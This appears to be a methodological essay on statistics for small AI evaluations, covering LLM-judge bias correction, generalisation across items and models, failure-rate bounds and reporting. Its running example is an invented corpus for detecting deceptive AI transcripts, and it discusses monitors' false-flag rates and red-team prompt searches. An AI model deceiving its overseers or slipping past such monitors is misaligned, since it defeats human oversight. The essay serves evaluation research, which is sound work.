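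The three annotators in Passos and colleagues' study disagreed on 129 comments, many of which quoted misogynistic language or used a stereotype ironically. The team regarded them as real borderline cases. They kept the majority label but recorded whether each label was unanimous, so other researchers can score models separately on the disputed comments.

The invented corpus fits mainly within the prescriptive approach, because whether an AI system was deceptive is supposed to be a fact about the system. Most people could therefore be wrong about a transcript, for example by mistaking an apologetic one for a deceptive one. But Smith and colleagues argue that what a system believed or wanted can be indeterminate. In that case, more annotators would only establish how the transcript strikes readers. The researchers could allow a third label, "cannot be determined", and exclude pairs that receive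 it from the accuracy score. Or they could ask a question that readers can answer, such as which transcript would leave a user with a false belief.

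## Correcting an LLM judge with a small set of human labels

In many evaluations, the second annotator is an LLM judge. Human grading is slow and expensive, and the UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes how researchers turned to language models as the number of evaluations grew. A judge can label thousands of responses, which almost removes the uncertainty from sampling items, but judges tend to favour longer answers, certain styles and keywords, and outputs from their own model family. Labelling more items doesn't correct these biases, so the interval narrows around the wrong value, as it does with a human annotator's systematic mistakes.

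### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed a general way to combine plentiful machine predictions with a few trusted measurements. They had sciences such as proteomics and astronomy in mind, but the method (PPI for short) also suits LLM judges. For an average, it resembles an older method from survey sampling and has three steps:

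1. Take the judge's mean over all items.
2. Have a human label a random subset, and subtract the judge's mean on that subset from the human's.
3. Add this difference to the judge's overall mean.

Suppose a model writes 120 responses, 15 in each of eight cells, as in the invented corpus. The judge labels 84 of them (70%) safe. A human then labels 50 randomly chosen responses without seeing the judge's labels.

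| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Human: safe | 29 | 3 |
| Human: unsafe | 6 | 12 |

On this subset the judge calls 35 responses safe (70%) and the human calls 32 safe (64%). The corrected estimate is 70% + (64% − 70%) = 64%, which equals the human's rate only because the judge's rate is the same on the subset as on all 120 responses. If the judge had called 37 of the 50 safe (74%) but still 70% of all 120, the subset would probably contain a higher share of safe responses than the rest, and the corrected estimate would be 60%.

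The judge's main contribution is precision. Let $n$ be the number of human labels, $N$ the total number of items, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the human labels and $\rho$ their correlation with the judge's labels. We can split each human label into a part that the judge's label predicts, with variance $\rho^2\sigma^2$, and a remainder with variance $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$. The method can average the predictable part over all $N$ items, but the remainder only over the $n$ that a human labelled. The variance of the estimate is therefore

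$$\frac{\rho^2\sigma^2}{N}+\frac{(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac nN\right)\right].$$

Combined with the judge's output, the $n$ human labels therefore give the same precision as $n$ times $1/(1-\rho^2(1-n/N))$ labels used alone. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.27, so the 50 labels give the precision of about 63. The margin shrinks from about ±13 points to ±12.

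This formula assumes that the evaluator multiplies the judge's scores by the best weight before making the correction. That weight is 0.63 here, and a weight of 1, as in the three steps above, gives almost the same margin. With a weaker judge, a weight of 1 can make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, even when the judge is biased. But evaluators usually estimate the weight from the same human labels. Arawjo notes that the estimated weight is noisy with 15 to 50 labels, so correcting with it can also do worse than using the human labels alone. The evalstats package stabilises the weight and widens the interval to allow for the weight's uncertainty.

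Even unlimited judge scores can't replace the human labels, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) emphasises. The next table shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision as 50 human labels combined with judge scores, assuming the best weight is known.

| Correlation with the human | 120 items | 1,200 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 55 | 59 | 60 |
| 0.6 | 63 | 76 | 78 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 129 | 139 |
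| 0.9 | 95 | 223 | 263 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and says that a judge below 0.2 isn't worth using. In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.36, which saves about 13 human labels. With only 120 responses, it may be simpler to have the human label 13 more, or all 120. The method is most useful when the full set is too large for people to label.

The judge's rate exceeds the human's by 6 points on the subset, but the interval for this bias runs from about −6 to 18 points. The lack of significance is not a good reason to drop the correction, because a small subset often fails to detect a real bias. The corrected interval already includes the uncertainty in the bias estimate.

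Several things can invalidate the correction. If the human labels only suspicious or easy responses, the judge's errors there may not resemble its errors elsewhere, so the labelled subset has to be random. Adjusting the judge's prompt after looking at the labelled items makes its errors look smaller than they are, so any tuning needs separate data. If the judge and the human agree on every item in a small subset, the method treats the judge as perfect, although 30 agreements out of 30 are compatible with a disagreement rate of 11%. Arawjo suggests handling this case by adding two imaginary disagreements per condition, one in each direction.

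Even when all this is done well, the method estimates how the human would have labeled all 120 responses, so any bias in the human's labels will also bias the corrected estimate.

### Why high agreement doesn't protect a comparison

Researchers often check a judge against some human labels, report a high agreement coefficient, and then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. The judge's bias cancels out of comparisons between conditions if it is the same in each one, but it can create a false effect if it differs. We can't tell which is the case from overall agreement.

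Suppose a human would call 70% of both long and short responses safe, and the judge disagrees with the human on 10% of each. All its errors on long responses label unsafe ones safe, and all its errors on short responses label safe ones unsafe. It therefore scores long responses at 80% and short ones at 60%, a false 20-point effect, even though its agreement with the human is 90% and its kappa is 0.76. With 60 responses of each length, this effect would be statistically significant about two times in three, and with 600 it almost always would be. A judge that mislabelled 20% of the responses at random would have a lower kappa, 0.56, but would create no effect of length.

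Arawjo simulated many such judges. Each simulation started from conditions with no real difference, then generated judge scores by adding bias and noise. The main set varied the number of items from 60 to 400, the number of human labels from 15 to 80, and the judge's bias up to 0.3 standard deviations of the human scores. It covered nine statistical tests, each run 200 times in each of 2,046 settings, for about 3.7 million trials.

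Tests on the raw judge scores had average false positive rates of 15% to 17%, depending on the test, instead of the intended 5%. After correction, the averages were between 4.4% and 5.3%. The uncorrected rates depend on the biases that Arawjo chose to simulate, so they can't be used to estimate how many published findings are false. On real judge data the uncorrected rates were 57% to 97%, but that check was deliberately harsh because it compared conditions with the same human labels and scored each condition with a different judge.

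On five-point rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement looked excellent. For several measures, including a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, the false-positive rate peaked at agreement of 0.80 to 0.90 and returned to the intended level only above 0.99. For yes-or-no labels, the false-positive rate fell as Cohen's kappa rose, but it was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

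The peak occurs because random noise lowers a judge's agreement with the human but also makes its bias harder to detect. Suppose two conditions have 200 items each, and a judge overrates one of them by 0.3 standard deviations. If the judge's random noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 on the same scale, its scores correlate with the human's at about 0.95, and a test finds the false effect 82% of the time. With the same bias and a noise of 2, the correlation falls to 0.45 and the test finds the false effect only 27% of the time.

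Arawjo also gives an example with 860 real essays on four topics. Six language models scored them, and their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with human ratings on a random subset of 30 essays per topic. The raw judge scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), but scores from trained raters, who had scored all 860 essays, did not (p = 0.47). The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on the five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. With the correction, the p-value was 0.31. When Arawjo redrew the subset 300 times, the corrected test found a difference in 5% of the draws. Arawjo chose these topics because their human scores were close, so the example shows that the problem can occur with real judges, but not how often.

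### Too few labels for each cell

To keep the judge's bias from distorting comparisons between cells, the evaluator would have to measure that bias in each cell. Fifty labels spread over eight cells come to about six per cell. With the variance and correlation from the example, six human labels alone would give a margin of about ±38 points, and adding the judge's scores for the other nine responses would reduce it to ±34. These figures are rough because the normal approximation is poor with so few labels.

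The evalstats package requires at least 15 human labels per condition before it reports corrected results, and Arawjo recommends 30. In a cell of 15 responses, meeting the minimum would mean labelling all of them, so the judge's scores would add nothing. The package also requires at least 50 items for a corrected comparison and can correct for only one factor at a time.

An evaluator might instead apply the overall correction to every cell, lowering each score by six points. This may make the average score more accurate, but it leaves the differences between cells unchanged, so any false effect in the judge's scores would remain.

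Main effects are easier to estimate. If 25 of the 50 labels are on long responses and 25 on short ones, the evaluator can correct the judge's scores for each group separately and compare the results. The margin on the effect of length is then about ±24 points, compared with ±27 from the human labels alone and ±17 if the human labelled all 120 responses.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of PPI that makes the correction within each stratum and then averages the results, weighted by each stratum's share of the items. This version also lets the evaluator rely on the judge more in some strata than in others. In the paper's simulations with two strata, it did no better than ordinary PPI when the judge behaved the same way in both. When the judge's bias differed between the strata, ordinary PPI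 was barely more precise than the human labels alone, while the stratified version was much more precise.

They also worked out that each stratum should receive human labels in proportion to its share of the items multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between human labels and (weighted) judge scores. A stratum where the judge's error varies widely therefore gets more labels for its size than one where the error is nearly constant, since a few labels are enough to measure a constant error. Nobody knows these standard deviations in advance, but the judge's confidence scores can give a rough estimate. On Seahorse, a dataset of document summaries, Fisch and colleagues divided 2,727 examples into ten strata by judge score. With 300 human labels, their interval was about as narrow as one from 600 human labels alone.

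That gain is in the precision of the overall average. The 300 labels average 30 per stratum, and the method wasn't designed to give a precise result for each stratum. Its coverage guarantee also holds only for large samples.

Stratifying helps less with a small corpus of yes-or-no labels. In the example, the difference between the human's and the judge's labels has a variance of about 0.18. If the judge's bias were ten percentage points above its average on long responses and ten below it on short ones, the difference between strata would contribute only 0.01 to that variance. Stratifying would therefore hardly change the margin of error, but it would still be sensible because it ensures that every cell has some human labels.

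Corrected results for individual cells require a larger evaluation. With 100 responses and 30 human labels in each of the eight cells, corrected estimates using the judge from the example would have margins of about ±15 points. That is 240 human labels in total, twice as many as labeling the whole original corpus would take.

### Modelling the judge's bias

An alternative is to build the judge into the statistical model. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out such a framework for the AI Security Institute, which calls LLM judges "autograders". They use Bayesian regression models in which a score depends on who graded the response as well as on what was graded. For the effect of length on safety labels, a simple version is

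$$\mathrm{logit}\,P(\text{safe})=\beta_0+\beta_1G+\beta_2L+\beta_3GL,$$

where $G$ is +1 for the judge and −1 for the human, and $L$ is +1 for long responses and −1 for short ones. A positive $\beta_1$ means that the judge is more lenient overall. The interaction $\beta_3$ shows whether its leniency depends on length, which is the kind of bias that creates false effects.

An evaluator who leaves out $\beta_3$ assumes that length affects both graders' labels equally. The estimated effect is then a blend of the two graders' effects, closer to the judge's because the judge gave 120 labels and the human gave 50. If the evaluator includes $\beta_3$ without restricting it, the effect on the human's labels is $2(\beta_2-\beta_3)$ on the logit scale, but only the 50 human labels determine it. To gain precision from the judge's labels, the evaluator needs a further assumption, such as a prior that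 keeps $\beta_3$ small, or a term for each item that links the two graders' labels. The result may then depend heavily on the prior, as with any hierarchical model of a few small cells.

The framework is better suited to finding out how graders differ. It can include several judges and humans, estimate how strict each one is, and test whether judges favour longer answers or outputs from their own model family. In one example, the graders' agreement was worse than chance by Krippendorff's alpha. When Dubois and colleagues removed each grader's average leniency from the model's predictions, agreement rose substantially, so most of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness. An agreement coefficient alone can't distinguish these from random inconsistency. But all their examples use simulated data, so they don't show how well the framework would work with a real judge and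 50 human labels.

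## From one corpus to a claim about a whole field

The researchers with the invented corpus would like to write in their abstract that language models can recognise deception, but their evidence is one model's answers to 120 items. To support the claim, they must generalise from these items to similar ones, from this model to others, and from this test to deception in general. At each step they need to know how much results vary across items, models or tests, and they can only learn that by testing several of each.

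| Claim | What the researchers need a sample of | What the corpus has |
|---|---|---|
| This model matched the labels on 70% of these items | Nothing more, though reruns show how stable the figure is | 120 items, one run |
| This model recognises deception in items like these | Items | 120 items |
| Language models recognise deception in items like these | Items and models | One model |
| Language models recognise deception | Items, models, kinds of deception and ways of testing for it | One model, two domains, one test format |

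Data from one model can't show how much models differ, so the corpus can't support even a wide interval for the claims in the last two rows.

### Fixed items and sampled items

Benchmark accuracy is accuracy on these items, while generalised accuracy extends to similar ones, and the two need different formulas for their margins. With the split of variance used earlier and ten runs per item, the margin is ±1.3 points for benchmark accuracy, where only the variation between runs counts, and ±7.2 points for generalised accuracy. NIST points out that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, is valid for generalised accuracy but makes the interval for benchmark accuracy too wide. An evaluator who reports this standard error is therefore giving the uncertainty for generalised accuracy, perhaps without realising it.

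Psychologists argued about this long before language models existed. To find out whether people read nouns faster than verbs, an experimenter might time 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If the analysis treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed, the experimenter can report a difference that holds only for those 40 words. Clark described this mistake in 1973 as the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, as Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez recount in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026). Forster and Dickinson later ran simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, and found that tests which ignored one source of variation could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Tests that allowed for both sources were very conservative when the items differed little.

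Evaluators of language models can easily repeat the mistake. Suppose 28 models are tested on the invented corpus, and length makes no difference to any of them. The share of models that get an item right varies across items, with a standard deviation of 30 points. By chance, the 60 long items will usually be a few points easier or harder than the 60 short ones, and all the models will share that difference. A paired test on the 28 differences between long and short scores will then give a false positive for length about two times in three. Testing more models makes false positives more frequent, because the test can then detect smaller chance differences between the two sets of items.

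Yarkoni extended the argument in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample, but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks and research sites, even though they mean to generalise over those too. Their verbal conclusions are therefore far broader than their statistics support.

A well-known claim about language models has been retested with the test items treated as a sample. The GSM-Symbolic study took 100 school mathematics problems and made 50 variants of each by changing names and numbers. All 25 models it tested tended to do worse on the variants, and the study concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz and colleagues repeated the test on 20 of the models, all open-weight, using a mixed model that gave each problem its own difficulty. The change in accuracy was significant for eight of them. The variants also contained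 larger numbers than the original problems, and after adjusting for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

Eight of the 20 results are still significant, when we would expect one on average if no model were affected, although the results aren't independent because the models were tested on the same problems. The other 12 results don't show that those models had no drop, since 100 original problems leave a margin of several points for each model. The data support the claim that some of these models did worse on the variants, but not a conclusion about reasoning in language models generally. The models whose drops remained significant also failed in different ways.

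### Similar to what?

Under Keller and colleagues' definition of generalised accuracy, the evaluator specifies which items count as similar. Epstein (2026) does so unusually clearly in *AusClinBench*. Its 142 questions cover Australian clinical rules, such as which medicines the state subsidises, and one general practitioner wrote all the questions and answers. Epstein acknowledges that the intervals apply only to the population of questions that this doctor would write about clear-cut, verifiable rules.

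This is a much narrower population than clinical practice. Over a third of the questions concern billing, because billing rules are precise and easy to check. The leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly (92.7%, interval 87.1% to 96.0%), but only 79.2% of those on subsidised medicines. A clinic that asked mostly about subsidised medicines might see accuracy closer to 79.2%, though that figure comes from only 24 questions.

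The labels also limit the claim. Epstein had set a rule for deciding whether the leading model met a 95% standard, and the result is undecided because the interval includes 95%. If the keys were wrong for two of the model's answers marked correct, the whole interval would fall below 95% and the result would be that models fail the standard. No one has yet independently reviewed the keys.

For some benchmarks, the number of items is a poor guide to how widely the results apply. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) observes that SWE-bench, a test of software repair, draws all its tasks from 12 Python projects. The number of tasks is the relevant sample size for predicting how a model would do on more tasks from those projects, but a claim about Python software in general rests on a sample of 12 projects, however many tasks there are. The paper found that public results from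 a handful of other systems were enough to plan for this when evaluating a typical new one.

### From four models to a fifth

Suppose the researchers test three more models on the invented corpus, and the four scores are 62%, 68%, 72% and 78%. The mean is 70% and the standard deviation, $s$, is 6.7 points. With $m$ models, the interval for the mean of the population they came from is

$$\bar a\pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m},$$

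where $\bar a$ is the mean score and $t$ is 3.18, the value from the t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The result is 59% to 81%. The researchers could say that models of this kind beat chance on average.

A reader who plans to use a fifth model needs a different interval. A prediction interval gives a range for the next score, so it has to include the spread between models as well as the uncertainty about their mean:

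$$\bar a\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1m}.$$

This comes to 46% to 94%. The fifth model could do no better than guessing, even though all four so far scored above 60%.

With the same mean and spread, six models would raise the lower limit of the prediction interval just above 50%. Adding more would help little, because the prediction interval settles at about 57% to 83%, even though the interval for the mean keeps shrinking. AusClinBench has scores for 28 models, from 51.5% to 92.7%. If we treat them as independent, the interval for their mean is about 67% to 76%, but the prediction interval for another model is about 46% to 96%, no narrower than the one from the four invented scores.

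Models from one developer usually share training data and methods, so they are not independent. If the models that scored 62% and 68% came from one family and those that scored 72% and 78% from another, it would be safer to treat the evaluation as a sample of two families, with means of 65% and 75%. With two observations, $t$ is 12.7, so the interval for the overall mean extends 64 points on either side and covers almost every possible score. The researchers would learn more from four models by four developers than from ten models by two.

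Models from different developers don't necessarily make independent errors. On one AusClinBench question about a recently changed vaccine recommendation, all 28 models were wrong, and 25 of them gave the earlier Australian rule. Their training data probably included the same outdated pages.

*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) reports a finding that did not hold across models. The study simulated groups of ten AI agents and varied how many had instructions to behave safely. Having more of these agents reduced a measure of harmful group behaviour in English but increased it in Japanese. When Fukui repeated the test with three model families, the English effect appeared in all three, but the Japanese reversal was specific to one model.

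Fukui calls the English effect "model-general". All three model families tested showed it, which is encouraging. But even if they were a random sample, the effect could be missing in up to 63% of families, because at that rate three random families would still all show it 5% of the time. Fukui also concludes that safety validated in English doesn't transfer to other languages. The reversal in one model shows that transfer can fail, but not that it generally does.

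The last step, from this test to deception in general, involves more than adding models, because the test format also affects how useful the same ability appears. Each test item pairs a deceptive transcript with an ordinary one, whereas someone who monitors AI systems sees single transcripts, nearly all of them honest. Under the standard model of signal detection, a system that picks the deceptive member of a pair 70% of the time would classify single transcripts correctly about 64% of the time. If one transcript in a hundred were deceptive, about 98% of those it flagged would be honest.

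### What a model can do and how often

Some claims about a field need very little data. One verified success is enough to show that a model can do something, no matter how many attempts failed or how hard the evaluators searched for the one that worked.

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a model had finished a cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the model can finish that range with the tools and time it had, but it doesn't show that the model could break into a real network with people defending it, which is a different existence claim.

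The success has to be hard to explain by luck or a scoring error. Nobody finishes a long attack by guessing, but a guess on one item of the invented corpus is right half the time, so one right answer doesn't show that a model can recognise deception. A single label error can also make a failure look like a success, so when a claim depends on one case, someone other than the annotator should check it.

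Showing that a model can succeed doesn't establish how often it does. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%. Estimating a rate also requires a sample that nobody selected for its results. If testers try hundreds of prompts until one makes a model misbehave, they have shown that it can misbehave, but the share of their prompts that worked reflects how they searched, not how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

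A comparison needs even more data. In May 2026 the Institute reported that a newer checkpoint of the model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The success rate doubled, but Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37, so these attempts alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, the Institute would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have 80% power. It may have other evidence of improvement, such as results on other tasks.

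### No failures in 15 trials

Claims of absence are the hardest to support, and a small evaluation often seems to offer one. Suppose a model behaves safely in all 15 trials of a cell. If its true failure rate is $p$, it does this with probability $(1-p)^{15}$. That probability falls to 5% at

$$p=1-0.05^{1/15}\approx0.18,$$

so the trials leave open a failure rate of up to about 18%. (This is a one-sided 95% limit. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval goes up to 22%.)

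| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even the last row may not be reassuring if the failure is serious, because a model that fails once in a thousand uses will fail about a thousand times in a million uses.

The limits also hold only if the evaluator notices every failure. If a judge detects only 80% of them, 15 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 23%. Fifteen runs of one prompt give an upper limit on the failure rate for that prompt, while 15 different prompts drawn at random give one on the average rate across the population they were drawn from. Neither is much evidence about prompts written to make the model fail.

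### Equivalence bounds and deception in text

Often the claim is that an effect is absent, for example that length makes no difference. A finite sample can't show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is too small to matter, provided that researchers have set a threshold for what matters. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, calls this threshold the smallest effect size of interest and says that researchers should choose and justify it before they see the data.

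An equivalence test then consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect below the lower bound and one to rule out an effect above the upper bound. With each test at the 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval lies between the bounds, so the equivalence test uses a 90% interval instead of the usual 95%.

In the invented corpus, the estimated interaction between length and domain was zero, with a 90% interval from −27 to 27 points. The researchers could therefore call the interaction negligible only if they would consider a 27-point interaction negligible.

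A study of deception in human writing is a harder case. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue in writing for statements they did or did not believe. The researchers collected 1,031 German texts in one round, 968 in a second, and 804 English texts, then tested cues that earlier research had linked to lying, such as fewer first-person pronouns. After a Bonferroni correction, no cue correlated significantly with deception in any of the three collections, and the paper describes the correlations as negligible.

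The lack of significance only weakly supports that word. *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?* (2024), an earlier analysis of the first collection, tested 128 cues. With that many tests and 1,031 texts, a correlation has to reach about 0.11 to be significant after correction for multiple tests, and a cue with a true correlation of 0.1 would reach that threshold only about 37% of the time.

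The correlations are better evidence. Without the correction, 13 cues were significant, with correlations between −0.095 and 0.068. The next table gives their approximate 90% intervals, which treat the 1,031 texts as independent even though 171 participants wrote them.

| Observed correlation | 90% interval | Inside ±0.1 | Inside ±0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.095 | −0.15 to −0.04 | No | Yes |
| 0.068 | 0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
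| 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | Yes | Yes |

All 128 cues are negligible in this collection if the smallest correlation that matters is 0.2, but some may not be if it is 0.1. In a balanced collection, a reader using a single cue could classify about 54% of texts correctly if its correlation were 0.1 and about 58% if it were 0.2, so it is reasonable to neglect a cue of either strength on its own.

Weak cues can add up, though. Twenty independent cues, each with a correlation of 0.1, would together allow an accuracy of about 67%. Velutharambath and colleagues partly answer this objection, because they also trained classifiers on all the cues at once and tested several language models, including GPT-4o, on the texts. Results on these collections stayed close to chance. Apart from one prompt that led a model to label nearly every text deceptive, the best scores across the prompts they compared were between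 0.53 and 0.57, where guessing scores about 0.5.

On an older collection of opinions about topics such as abortion, a fine-tuned model scored almost 0.8. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that it had learned regularities in how that dataset was made, not signs of lying. *UNIDECOR* (2023) lends this some support, because it compared many collections and found no linguistic cue consistent across them. But we would see the same inconsistency if only some kinds of lie left traces in text. Velutharambath and colleagues also argue that their observations are largely independent of language, which is a lot to conclude from German and English.

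The paper is more careful than its title. It covers only low-stakes deception and notes that the null results may come from how the texts were collected or which features were measured. It also suggests that people who write to persuade may sound alike whether or not they are lying. Within those limits, the evidence for an absence is good. It has little bearing on the invented corpus, whose transcripts record what AI systems did as well as what they wrote.

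### A few items under a prominent figure

A large evaluation can have very few tasks at the point that matters most. METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems, describes models by their time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. In May 2026, METR gave the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as "at least 16 hours", but only five of the 228 tasks in its suite were that long.

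A time horizon comes from a curve fitted to the results on tasks of all lengths. The shorter tasks therefore affect the estimate at 16 hours, but their effect depends on the shape of the curve, which can be checked at that length only with the longest tasks. Five tasks are too few for that check. If a model completed all five, the exact interval for its success rate would be 48% to 100%, which still includes the 50% that defines the horizon. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and "at least" is the right form for such a result. Anyone who plots the figure as an ordinary data point, or calculates a growth rate from it, leaves out that warning.

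Pooling over models can also hide how few questions a stratum contains. AusClinBench includes questions on which the official guideline gives no directive, so the right answer is to say so. Models gave a directive anyway in 82% of their 140 answers, and an interval that treated those answers as independent would run from 75% to 88%. But the answers came from 28 models responding to the same five questions. For a claim about how models behave whenever a guideline gives no directive, the sample is therefore five questions, all about immunisation.

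### Combining small evaluations

Several small evaluations can together support a claim that none could support alone. Suppose six teams each build a corpus like the invented one, test different models, and estimate how much better the models do on long transcripts than on short ones. Their estimates are 13, −1, 22, 4, 17 and 5 points, each with a margin of about ±16. Only two of the intervals exclude zero, so a reader who counted significant results might conclude that the effect usually fails to replicate.

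A meta-analysis averages the estimates instead. It weights each estimate by $1/(\mathrm{SE}^2+\tau^2)$, where SE is the estimate's standard error and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true effects across evaluations, so more precise estimates get more weight. This is a hierarchical model with evaluations in place of cells. Here the weights are equal and the average is 10 points. The spread of the six estimates gives an interval of about 1 to 19, so together the evaluations provide evidence of an effect that most of them did not detect on their own.

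The average means little if the effects run in opposite directions. In the datasets that Velutharambath and colleagues compared, a measure of how authentic a text sounds correlated with truthfulness in people's opinions but with deception in their descriptions of personal plans. Pooling those correlations would cancel them out and suggest that the cue is never informative. With enough evaluations, researchers can ask what separates the positive results from the negative ones, but with six they can do little more than report the spread.

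Averaging also doesn't remove errors that all the studies share. If all six teams used the same LLM judge, and that judge overrated answers about long transcripts by five points more than answers about short ones, the combined estimate would be five points too high, with a narrower interval around it.

Selective publication does more damage. Suppose the four teams without a significant result never publish. A reader who combines the two remaining estimates, 22 and 17, gets an effect of about 20 points with an interval of 8 to 31. The estimate has doubled and the interval lies well above zero, even though neither paper contains an error. Small evaluations are especially vulnerable because, like single cells, they reach significance mainly when their estimates are too large.

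Meta-analysts sometimes detect selective publication by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones. That check needs studies of different sizes, so it can't be done with two small evaluations. A list of evaluations that teams registered before running them is better, because it shows how many results are missing. Unpublished failures undermine claims about how often success occurs, but not the claim that success is possible, which needs only one verified case.

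### Claims about current models

The models in an evaluation are a sample from one period. A prediction interval for the next model assumes that it comes from the same population, but developers try to make new models different from earlier ones.

AusClinBench's July 2026 result was sound for the ten models tested, but its claim about "frontier models" lasted only two months. Epstein tested the models against a threshold of 90% and concluded that frontier models measurably failed, because the leading model's whole interval lay below the threshold. The best of those models on the benchmark's present scoring, Claude Fable 5, has 82.2%, with an interval of 75% to 88%. In September GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7%, with an interval that includes 90%, and Epstein withdrew the finding. By then the threshold had gone up to 95%, a change made after the September results were known, but the verdict is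 undecided at either value.

The same caution applies to the study of human deception, whose largest models were GPT-4o and a version of Llama 3. Its results are good evidence that those models could not tell sincere from insincere arguments. The paper's suggestion that text-based models may fall short no matter how advanced they are is a conjecture about models that nobody has tested.

Developers can change the system behind a model's name, so the name alone doesn't date a result. Epstein warns that a later run under the same name isn't the same measurement. Three of the 28 models also ran through a different service, with settings that Epstein could not record, so Epstein treats their scores as a separate group.

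Reference labels go out of date too. One AusClinBench question asked how long a teenager should take preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. The answer key came from a 2017 article, but the Australian guideline changed in 2020. Under the old key, 19 of the 28 models lost the point for giving the current answer, and eight earned it for giving the outdated one.

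## How to report the results

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at six leading conferences up to 2024. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Any use at all would count, even a Wald interval on 15 items.

The 16% depends mostly on single labels, because one primary reviewer coded each article and only 46 articles, chosen at random, had a second full review. Agreement averaged 0.52 over 30 questions on the Brennan-Prediger kappa, which takes chance agreement to be 1 divided by the number of options. On a yes-or-no question, this would mean that the reviewers agreed on 76% of articles, which implies that each made errors at a rate of about 14%. If reviewers had made random errors at that rate about statistics, the true share would be only about 3%. If they had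 overlooked tests in appendices, it would be higher than 16%. Checking whether an article reports an interval is probably easier than answering most of the other questions, so the error may be small, but the average agreement doesn't show whether it is.

### What official guidance leaves open

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, its guidance for third-party evaluators. *Best Practice* recommends a power analysis where possible, several runs per item, and a standard error, confidence interval or credible interval with the results. It also recommends checking LLM judges against human labels on a representative sample.

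The document gives no interval formula or minimum number of items, so a report could meet the recommendation by giving a standard error of zero for a cell with 15 of 15 correct. The document also does not cover how to interpret results, how to test the way models tend to behave, or the particular problems of testing agents, although small cells are common in both kinds of test.

It recommends that evaluators who adjust their prompts typically use 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keep the rest for the final result, which is hard to do with few items. In the invented corpus, that would leave 24 to 36 items for the result, or between three and five per cell. The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of each set matters more. With a corpus this small, it would be better to write a few extra items for tuning and keep all 120 for the result.

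In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of similar guidance, NIST AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the draft's reporting practices, which include qualifying claims and giving item-level results as well as averages. The Princeton researchers add that nobody should present a single run as proof of reliable capability, and they ran each task five times in their own work. None of the practices they discuss is specific to small cells.

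### An order for the results

The following order puts the most precise results first and gives readers what they need to check them.

1. State the planned question and the contrast that tests it. The comparison of long, high-stakes items with short, low-stakes ones is evidence only if the researchers chose it in advance. The Network describes preregistration as including a draft of the report itself, so researchers could write the results paragraph beforehand and leave blanks for the numbers.
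2. Print the count for every cell, such as 11 of 15, and account for any missing items. A score of 67% could mean 10 of 15 or 2 of 3. With the counts, readers can calculate whichever interval they prefer.
3. Report the overall score and the main effects before discussing any cell. They use all 120 items, whereas readers who start with the cells will look for patterns in the noisiest numbers.
4. Name the interval method. For 11 of 15, the Wald interval excludes chance and the Wilson interval includes it, so "95% confidence interval" isn't specific enough.
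5. Say what the interval treats as independent, which may be items, scenarios or runs. If the 120 items share 15 scenarios, the interval for the overall score has to be wider. Also say whether the interval is for benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy, since NIST warns that common ways of reporting may conflate different notions of performance.
6. Name the correction for multiple tests and list every test it covers, including those that found nothing. As the translation study by Zhou and colleagues showed, the choice of tests can change the verdict.
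7. Say who labelled which items and what they could see. Annotators can work without seeing the model's answers or each other's labels. But nobody can hide a transcript's length from the person reading it, so the report should say that the annotator knew that condition.
8. Give the agreement between annotators before anyone discussed or corrected a label. Adjudication improves the labels, but it also removes the disagreements that readers need to know about.
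9. Repeat the main analysis on the items where both annotators agree.

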